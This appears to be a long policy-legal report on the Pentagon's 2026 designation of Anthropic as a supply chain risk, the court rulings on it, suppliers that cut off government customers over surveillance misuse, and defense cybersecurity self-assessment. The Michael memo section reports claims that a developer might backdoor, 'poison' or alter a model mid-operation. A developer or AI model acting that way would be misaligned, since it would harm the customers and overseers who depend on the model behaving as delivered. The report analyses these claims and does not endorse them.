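This leverage is greatest for unclassified work, where a developer can describe what happened. On a classified network, employees who discover a violation may be committing a crime if they tell a reporter, and the same secrecy can defeat a lawsuit. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors blamed the failure of a stealth aircraft project partly on the government's refusal to share what it knew about stealth. The Supreme Court found that judges could not examine this defense without exposing state secrets. It left both sides where they stood, so the contractors kept the money they had received and the government owed them nothing more. If a court did the same in a dispute over classified use of an AI model, the agency would have gone on using the model.

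## The cost to a developer of insisting on its restrictions

The US government can do much more than switch suppliers when a developer insists on a use restriction. In early 2026 it tried to shut Anthropic out of all federal work and to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company. One federal court ruled these measures illegal, but another upheld the order that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. The second court's reasoning could apply to most suppliers that can enforce limits on their products.

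### The measures against Anthropic

President Trump's order of February 27 was permanent and covered every agency, including those with no role in national security. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that agencies began to comply the same day. GSA announced it was suspending Claude on its AI platform for agencies, and a State Department message told staff to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The housing finance regulator also dropped Claude.

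Hegseth's announcement that evening barred any company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to the military. Taken literally, this meant that a cloud company with an Army contract could no longer rent servers to Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban, but they would not agree to a court order against it, and Hegseth had not withdrawn it by late August.

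The formal designations of March 3 were narrower. Hegseth made one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts involving national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. He made the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Just Security described § 3252 as a tailored power to protect the most sensitive military systems and argued that Hegseth's public statements went far beyond it. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

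Hegseth had also threatened to get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. He never used it, and it is unclear whether a law that can force a company to deliver a product can also force it to give up a contract term. An order to deliver Claude would leave in place any refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model, and the Pentagon would need Anthropic to train a new model to remove them.

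The district court blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation on March 26, after nearly four weeks. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that under the full measures it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut this estimate. Its lawyers cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as evidence that the designation had done little harm, but the injunction was already in force, so that growth shows little about the effect of the full measures.

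### The reasons in Michael's memo

The Pentagon's case for the § 3252 designation rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote on March 2, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed". He also thought the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, or contain hidden biases or backdoors.

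The government later dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivery. That risk exists with any AI supplier, as the government conceded, so its lawyers had to explain why Anthropic was less trustworthy than the others. Michael's memo gave four reasons:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that constrained the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law".
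2. It wanted an approval role in operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
4. Its leaders questioned a military use of Claude that its contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted.

Nothing in the evidence supported the alleged approval role, but the complaints about contract terms and questions should worry other developers, because Michael counted both as evidence that a supplier was dangerous. Any use restriction that forbids something legal limits the Pentagon more than the law does, and a developer that cannot see the Pentagon's prompts has to ask questions.

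### The two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under § 4713 go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains this division and quotes the appeals court's opinion at length. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
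|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | September 25, 2026, by Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Definition of the risk | "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
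| Whether an openly stated contract limit can count | No, the law concerns covert and hostile acts | Yes, motive and secrecy do not matter |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term it considered essential |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the measures took effect | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |
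| Result | Designation, contractor ban and most agencies' bans unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Lin interpreted § 3252 in light of its purpose. Lawfare recounts that Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States just because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". If it did, she reasoned, the law would hardly limit the defense secretary.

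She also found that the Pentagon had skipped most of the safeguards in the statute and its own rules. Hegseth had to decide that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. The rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead.

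The government's best argument for a designation was that not renewing Anthropic's contracts would leave Claude inside other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seem able to handle it. Her example, a rule against large subcontracts with debarred companies, is weaker than it looks because it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. But the Pentagon could have addressed the problem by telling its prime contractors not to use Claude in their Pentagon work, without calling Anthropic an adversary.

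The D.C. Circuit majority relied more on deference and dictionary definitions. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires bad intent, so the court considered what Anthropic does with its product, not why. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited the restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

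The two courts seem to disagree about why the government acted, and the timing supports both of them. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and presented it as the consequence of rejecting a contract term, which fits the D.C. Circuit's account. But a disagreement over a military contract does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why contractors had to stop trading with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion, while Lin had to explain all the measures together, including the insults in the announcements. The government may have had one motive for the exclusion and another for the wider punishment.

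The findings on notice are harder to reconcile. In August the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese company, holding that the Pentagon should have given it notice and a chance to answer the unclassified evidence before publicly listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic got its notice by email on March 4, the day after Hegseth's determination. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows that Anthropic did not receive the government's decision on its request for reconsideration until June.

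### How far the D.C. Circuit's definition reaches

Judge Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition of supply chain risk. She concluded from the text and legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary must be mistaken in reporting that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition, because that contradicts the passages CCIA quotes with page numbers and would leave her no reason to dissent on this ground.

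The wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb, and the § 4713 definition lacks "adversary", which § 3252 contains. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

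The majority's definitions also seem too broad for a law about security threats. If Bitmanagement's program for limiting simultaneous users had worked, it would have controlled how the company's software operated and blocked some sailors from using it. Under these definitions, a common licensing limit could therefore count as manipulation. The supplier would then depend mainly on the Pentagon judging that the limit did not endanger national security, and the court said it would defer heavily to such judgments.

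Henderson wrote that, in the majority's view, a contractor is certain to manipulate its product if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A restriction that an AI developer cannot enforce does little to constrain the Pentagon, but on that view, the more effectively the developer can enforce it, the better the developer fits the definition of a supply chain risk.

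OpenAI in some ways fits the designation better than Anthropic, because it claims control over its safeguards after deployment and Anthropic had no such control. The Pentagon has not designated OpenAI, so in practice a developer can keep strong safeguards as long as officials tolerate them. But OpenAI would have to consider the ruling before it blocked a use that the Pentagon insisted was lawful.

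Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. In the petition, Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other US businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

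Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the disagreement with Lin give the other judges reasons to reconsider the case.

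The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so no higher court has yet reviewed Lin's view of the case.

### What the next developer can expect

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes. The rulings differ on whether the Pentagon may also call the developer a security risk and keep its product out of other companies' military work. For now it may do so under § 4713, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands and Lin's ruling covers only the other statute. Neither ruling gives legal support to the ban on all dealings with military contractors.

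Even an unlawful ban can be hard to undo. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban by quietly declining to hire contractors that ignored it. She could rule against the order Hegseth posted online, but a contractor that lost a bid would struggle to prove it lost because it used Claude.

Contractors may also go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping can make sense for a company that would otherwise need separate tools for its military projects and its other work. Anthropic would then lose commercial work that the designation does not cover.

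The constitutional part of Lin's ruling gives the most protection to a developer that argues in public. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the evidence came largely from officials' complaints about its statements to the press. A developer that refused the same terms in private would have a weaker free speech claim, although Lin's reading of § 3252 would still help it. Arguing in public therefore helps a developer legally but also carries a commercial risk, since in the memo Anthropic's statements to the press counted as a reason to distrust it.

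AFPI, the think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But it argued that she had underestimated what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier whose product is critical to its missions. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject a supplier's terms before it depends on the product, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier over terms it had accepted for two years.

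Smaller developers would find this much harder to survive. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits and had many commercial customers to fall back on. It also received supporting briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and several trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. A startup with one large Pentagon contract might run out of money in the weeks before a judge could act.

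Neither court decided whether the government had broken a use restriction. The D.C. Circuit noted a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, but did not need to resolve it to uphold the exclusion. Developers still have no ruling on what "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare" means in such a contract. The government took these measures against a company that had only declined to remove two restrictions. A developer that accused the Pentagon of a breach and suspended its service would give officials a stronger argument, because it would have denied them the use of the product.

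### The Pentagon's reliance on Claude

Anthropic had some bargaining power too, because the Pentagon wanted Claude. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". His threat to invoke the Defense Production Act makes sense only if the Pentagon thought it needed the model. Even the order banning Claude gave the military six months to stop using it.

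Michael kept negotiating after the designation. He seems to have sent new contract language with his March 4 email, and said he was running out of time. Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. If so, the designation was partly a bargaining tactic, and other developers can expect the Pentagon to use such threats even when it wants to keep the product.

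Anthropic gained new leverage in April with Mythos, a model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials before the release and later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office began setting up procedures for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency started deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then telling the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's products endangered its systems.

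Officials were evidently willing to work with a company they had called a threat, but their interest in Mythos did not stop the government from defending the designations in both courts. Reliance on AI even hurt Anthropic in one respect, because judges were less willing to interfere with the supply of technology that seemed important. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a war.

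A developer's leverage also depends on its competitors. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and by May eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but both companies had signed. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use a weaker model. Once one capable competitor accepts the Pentagon's terms, a developer that holds out can delay being replaced only while its model is clearly better or switching is difficult.

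## Suppliers that cut off government customers for misuse

A few technology suppliers have cut off government customers for misuse without going to court. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit, the spyware company Paragon Solutions stopped supplying Italy, and the phone-forensics company Cellebrite cut off customers in Serbia. In all three cases the supplier acted after outsiders discovered the misuse and published it.

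No AI developer appears to have publicly cut off a government customer for misuse in 2026. Microsoft's case is the closest example because the company withdrew AI services as well as data storage.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both sides then built the unit a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, revealed that the unit had used this area to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The investigation was based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft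 and Israeli intelligence.

Microsoft had already looked for violations. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. That does not explain why it missed the recordings, which were in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands.

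An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the project's purpose, since the unit had told them it was running out of server space for audio files. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had never been aware of the surveillance. Both accounts could be true if the subsidiary didn't share its suspicions with headquarters. In May 2026, Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reported that a team from abroad had examined how reliably the Israeli branch reported to global management. Ynet attributed the sudden departure of the branch's general manager to that review. Microsoft declined to comment on the review.

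The ministry was an ordinary commercial customer, so Microsoft enforced its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. "Mass surveillance" is as imprecise as Anthropic's red line, but this mattered little here because recording a whole population's calls is mass surveillance on any reasonable definition.

Microsoft opened a second review on August 15, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The review covered Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The reviewers found that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions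 based on this evidence. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

A supplier can therefore build a reasonable case from billing and usage records without reading any prompts. It helps if the contract lets the supplier keep those records, which GSA's new clause may not do.

The withdrawal came too late to stop Unit 8200 from keeping the recordings. The unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to the Guardian's report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, but it already had an agreement with Google and the Israeli government to provide cloud services.

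Microsoft also kept most of its business with the Israeli military. It would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to an AP story carried by SecurityWeek. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had reason to play down the effect, but the early transfer of the data makes the claim plausible.

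Microsoft stopped providing the surveillance system, but there is little sign that the surveillance ended. Lawfare concluded from the episode that technology companies have gained a new practical ability to regulate state surveillance, which overstates what Microsoft achieved.

In June 2026 Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged and announced five improvements. Microsoft will review national security deals more carefully before signing, re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States, and revisit its policies as circumstances change. It will also give employees more guidance and more ways to report concerns, including anonymously. None of these steps involves checking what a customer stores, though they could well have exposed the Unit 8200 project earlier if someone in the Israeli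 branch had been willing to report it.

### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, founded in Israel and now owned by American investors, sells Graphite, spyware that can read the encrypted messages on a phone. Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies began working with the company in 2023. Their contracts banned them from using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists, according to *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), a report by COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies.

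Paragon told the committee that it does not know whom its customers target. Graphite records every operation in an audit log that the customer cannot delete, but the log is stored on the customer's server. The committee could visit the agencies and search the logs, while Paragon could not do so without the agencies' permission.

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, discovered the attacks because they exploited a flaw in its app. The attacker added the target to a group and sent a PDF file, which installed the spyware without the target opening it. WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, fixed the flaw in December and alerted about 90 targets worldwide on January 31, 2025. Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* reports that seven of them were in Italy. Those seven included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini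 and Giuseppe Caccia, who helped found a group that rescues migrants at sea.

Citizen Lab, a research lab at the University of Toronto, found traces of Graphite on both activists' phones. Its report *Graphite Caught* confirmed that Graphite had also been used against a second Fanpage journalist, whom Apple had warned in April.

Paragon and the Italian government disagree about who ended their relationship. Less than a week after WhatsApp's alert, the Guardian reported that Paragon had terminated the contract (excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). An Italian minister denied this (ANSA, 2025). Paragon later said it had offered a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had terminated the contracts because Italy refused the offer.

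Intelligence officials gave a different account in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*. They said both sides agreed to suspend Graphite on February 14 and signed a document ending the relationship on April 12. They had rejected Paragon's proposal to check the logs as invasive, because it would have exposed confidential data to a private foreign company and damaged their reputation with allied services.

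The signed document supports the officials' claim that the termination was formally mutual. But the domestic agency's contract had almost seven months left, and nothing suggests that the agencies wanted to give up Graphite before WhatsApp exposed its use. Paragon may well have forced the decision and then accepted wording that spared its customer embarrassment. COPASIR also found that the February suspension covered only new targets.

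The contract ban seemed clear, since it named two groups the agencies were not allowed to target. The agencies admitted monitoring Casarini and Caccia, and a government under-secretary had authorized the use of Graphite in September 2024. The agencies told the committee that they had still complied with the contract, because they had targeted the men over possible involvement in irregular immigration and not as human rights activists.

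Under that reading, the ban protects hardly anyone, because an agency can nearly always give another reason for its interest in an activist. Here the other reason was closely tied to the activism. The committee found the surveillance lawful, so only the contract might have forbidden it. Use restrictions exist for such cases, and the customer interpreted this one in its own favor. A Pentagon lawyer could use the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's March wording in much the same way.

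The committee searched the agencies' logs and found no sign that they had targeted Cancellato, but it noted that Paragon's foreign customers could also target Italian numbers. In March 2026, prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked his phone (Citizen Lab, *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware*, 2026). In June, *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reported that Paragon had not answered the requests prosecutors had sent through Israel. The investigation was still open in late November (Il Post, *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata*, 2026). Paragon's withdrawal ended Italy's use of Graphite but did not establish whether Italy had broken the ban on targeting journalists.

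### Cellebrite and NSO Group

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells tools that police use to unlock phones and copy their contents. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used these tools on the phones of journalists and activists, in some cases to install spyware. In February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had investigated the allegations under its ethics and integrity policies and had stopped "the relevant customers", which it did not name, from using its products.

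NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, said in its 2021 transparency report that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in revenue. If this is accurate, suppliers sometimes enforce their terms at considerable expense without telling the public. But NSO did not identify the customers, so outsiders cannot check what they did or how NSO found out. NSO also had a commercial reason to publish the figures, since it was defending itself against accusations that it tolerated abuse.

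### How the cases compare

| | Microsoft and Israel | Paragon and Italy | Cellebrite and Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term or policy | Standard terms banning mass surveillance of civilians | Contract ban on targeting journalists and human rights activists | Ethics and integrity policies |
| Who revealed the use | Journalists, through leaks and insiders | WhatsApp, Apple and Citizen Lab | Amnesty International |
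| What the supplier could see | Billing and usage records; it did not open customer files | Neither targets nor collected data, by its own account | Not disclosed |
| Time from disclosure to action | 7 weeks | 2 weeks to suspension, 10 to termination | About 10 weeks |
| What the customer lost | Some storage and AI subscriptions | Graphite | Cellebrite's products, for unnamed agencies |
| Replacement | Reportedly planned to use Amazon's cloud | Not known | Not known |

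These three suppliers acted within about ten weeks of the disclosures, while the software companies that sued the US government over license limits waited years for a result. The suppliers did not need a judge to find a breach. Microsoft acted on evidence that supported only parts of the allegations, though it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

But the times in the table are measured from disclosure, and the misuse began much earlier. Unit 8200 and Microsoft were working closely on the project by early 2022, more than three years before the Guardian's article. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance did not stop the unit during that time. A developer that relies on outsiders to detect violations should expect similar delays.

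Outsiders may also find misuse of AI harder to detect than misuse of spyware. Spyware leaves traces on the victim's phone, which a laboratory can examine without the government's cooperation. An AI model that searches location data an agency has already bought leaves no trace on the phones of the people it profiles, and they have no reason to suspect anything. The Microsoft case is the more relevant precedent, but it depended on insiders willing to talk and on leaked company documents. Such disclosures are much riskier on a classified network.

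The three cases are a small and skewed sample. A supplier that notices a violation through its own monitoring can quietly warn the customer, restrict its access or decline to renew the contract, and neither side has much reason to announce it. Cases found by journalists and researchers are therefore more likely to become public. The three cases don't show how often suppliers detect misuse themselves, although Microsoft failed to detect it on its own servers despite a review aimed at the customer involved.

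Misuse that nobody notices also goes unrecorded, and governments can hide even suspected misuse. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, interviewed people targeted with spyware in five European countries. Those in Spain and Hungary could not obtain basic information about the surveillance because the authorities cited national security. A supplier that depends on public reporting would probably not learn enough about such cases to act.

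All three suppliers also acted against foreign governments, so none risked the kind of retaliation that Anthropic faced from its own. Israel could not exclude Microsoft from American government contracts, and Italy had no equivalent of the Defense Production Act that it could use against a company in Israel. Microsoft was large enough that the dispute worried Israel more than it worried the company. Ynet described fears in Israel's technology industry that the dispute had damaged the country's standing within Microsoft.

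## Self-assessment and audit under defense cybersecurity clauses

Defense cybersecurity clauses provide a long record of what happens when a customer rarely checks whether suppliers meet a contract duty. The Pentagon sets the terms and its suppliers must comply, which reverses the roles in an AI use restriction. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors to apply a detailed security standard to sensitive information on their own networks, but for most of that time it relied on their own word that they did. Auditors found widespread failures. The Pentagon then spent six years building a program of outside assessments, and in July 2026 it suspended the main part just under four months before the start date.

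### The clause and its 2017 deadline

DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, sets the basic duty. It protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive material such as the technical drawings of a weapon part. A contractor that keeps CUI on its own computers must meet the requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The contractor must also report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours and include the same clause in any subcontract that involves CUI.

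NIST SP 800-171 contains 110 requirements. Some are easy to meet, such as locking an account after several failed logins. Others, such as using only encryption that the government has validated, can force a small company to replace software it depends on.

The clause gave contractors until December 31, 2017 to meet the standard. About three months before that date, the Pentagon issued guidance that softened the deadline by letting a contractor document its compliance with a written security plan and a list of the gaps it still planned to close. Contractors did not routinely have to submit either document. A company bidding for a contract represented that it would meet the requirements, and usually nobody asked for proof. When the deadline passed, every contractor that handled CUI had promised to meet the standard, but the Pentagon knew very little about which ones did.

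### How a contractor works out its score

The Pentagon began requiring cybersecurity scores in late 2020, when an interim rule added two more clauses. DFARS 252.204-7019 required bidders covered by the standard to have a score no more than three years old in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a Pentagon database. DFARS 252.204-7020 required them to give government assessors access to their systems if the Pentagon wanted to check. Most contractors calculated their own scores. The second clause assigned these scores a "low" confidence level because they were self-generated.

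The contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap endangers the information. Suppose a machine shop has no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and never scans its network for vulnerabilities. Each of those gaps costs 5 points. It has not assessed its security risks, which costs 3. Its computers do not lock when idle and they allow unlimited password guesses, which costs 1 point each:

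110 − (5 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 95

Anyone who guessed an employee's password could log in as that employee, even though this score sounds good. The possible deductions add up to 313, so a contractor that had only written a security plan would score 110 − 313 = −203.

The arithmetic is simple, but the contractor must first make several judgments. The method gives partial credit for only two requirements, multifactor authentication and encryption, so for every other requirement the contractor must decide whether a half-finished measure counts as finished. It also decides which computers the assessment covers. If the machine shop forgets an old file server that still holds drawings for the Navy, it can post a score that is far too high even if it assesses the rest of its network carefully.

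The 2020 clauses required bidders to post a score but did not set a minimum. A contractor could comply by posting an accurate score of 40 and the date by which it expected to reach 110. It still had a reason to post a higher score, because the officials awarding the contract could see it. Some posted scores were far from accurate. MORSECORP, which later settled a False Claims Act case, posted a score of 104, and a consultant afterward scored it at −142.

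### What the auditors found

The best-documented test of the original clause is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, conducted the audit at the defense secretary's request. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors that held Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million, without using a statistical method. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company had no contract involving CUI, or it kept the CUI on government systems. They audited the remaining nine and revisited a tenth contractor from an earlier audit.

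Auditors found deficiencies at all nine contractors, including missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords, vulnerabilities the contractors had not found or fixed, and poor protection for controlled unclassified information (CUI) on removable media such as USB drives. The missing or weak protections were basic, and the deadline for having them in place had passed more than a year before the report came out.

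The nine contractors were not chosen by a statistical method, so their results cannot give a failure rate for the whole industry. But if half of all contractors had been free of such problems, the chance that nine picked at random would all have them would be about 1 in 500. This is a rough guide because the auditors may have tended to pick risky companies. Even so, it is hard to believe that most contractors had fully met the standard. The audit did not test the accuracy of SPRS scores, which contractors were not yet posting.

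The findings about the Pentagon are more relevant to what happens when no one checks compliance. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying, before or after the award, that a contractor met the requirements. They did not always know which contracts involved CUI, and they often failed to mark documents containing it. A contractor could therefore break the clause partly because the Pentagon had not identified the information that needed protection.

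Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Pentagon. Because contractors report these themselves, the count leaves out any intrusion that nobody noticed or admitted. Even a known problem could go unfixed. In one case, classified information stayed unprotected in a contractor's commercial cloud and webmail for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible Pentagon agency acted promptly.

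The auditors recommended that the Pentagon validate contractors' compliance at least once a year. When they published the report, 25 of their 49 recommendations were unresolved because officials had not replied or had not fully addressed them. The auditors wanted the Pentagon to require 15-character passwords and accounts that lock after 15 minutes of inactivity, but the office of the chief information officer answered that government-wide rules on CUI prohibited such demands. Some apparent failures may therefore reflect disagreement about how strict the requirements are.

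In November 2023, the Inspector General published a special report drawing on five audits since 2018. Weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication were again among the common problems, and contracting officials were still not verifying compliance. The 2019 audit was one of the five, so the report is not an independent second estimate, but it suggests that the problems were not limited to the nine companies.

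The most direct test of self-assessment would compare the scores contractors posted with the scores they received from DIBCAC, the Pentagon's team of cybersecurity assessors. The Pentagon has both sets of scores but does not appear to have published a systematic comparison. Such a comparison could mislead if DIBCAC visited the most important or most suspicious contractors, because they would not be a typical sample.

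Vendors' surveys do not fill the gap. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys of defense contractors, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. The pattern in the headline is plausible, but both companies sell compliance products or services and benefit when contractors feel unprepared. Surveys of this kind also rely on contractors' assessments of themselves, so they share the weakness of the self-assessment scores.

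The Pentagon's own systems did not fully meet comparable requirements either. In May 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed about 2,900 Pentagon systems that handled CUI. It found that the Pentagon had implemented 70 to 79 percent of the requirements it was then planning to impose on contractors. This finding was also largely a self-assessment, because it relied on the Pentagon's own reports and data. If an organization with the Pentagon's budget fell that far short, many contractors' failures probably reflect the difficulty of the work more than dishonesty.

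### The plan for outside assessment

The Pentagon responded to the 2019 audit with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which mostly kept the existing security requirements and added ways to check compliance. The program has three levels, and the level required depends on the information a contract involves (GAO, *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity*, 2026).

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
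|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor, or a private assessment firm if the CUI is defense related | Every 3 years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110 plus 24 enhanced ones | DIBCAC | Every 3 years |

Private assessment firms, which the contractor hires and pays, would have done most of the outside checking. A separate accreditation body, The Cyber AB, authorizes these firms. CMMC also required a Level 2 contractor to score at least 88 points for a conditional pass and then close the remaining gaps within 180 days.

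The program still depended on self-assessment between assessors' visits. A certificate would last three years, and each year a company official would affirm that the contractor still met the requirements. If a contractor let its defenses lapse a month after the assessor left, the Pentagon might not find out for almost three years.

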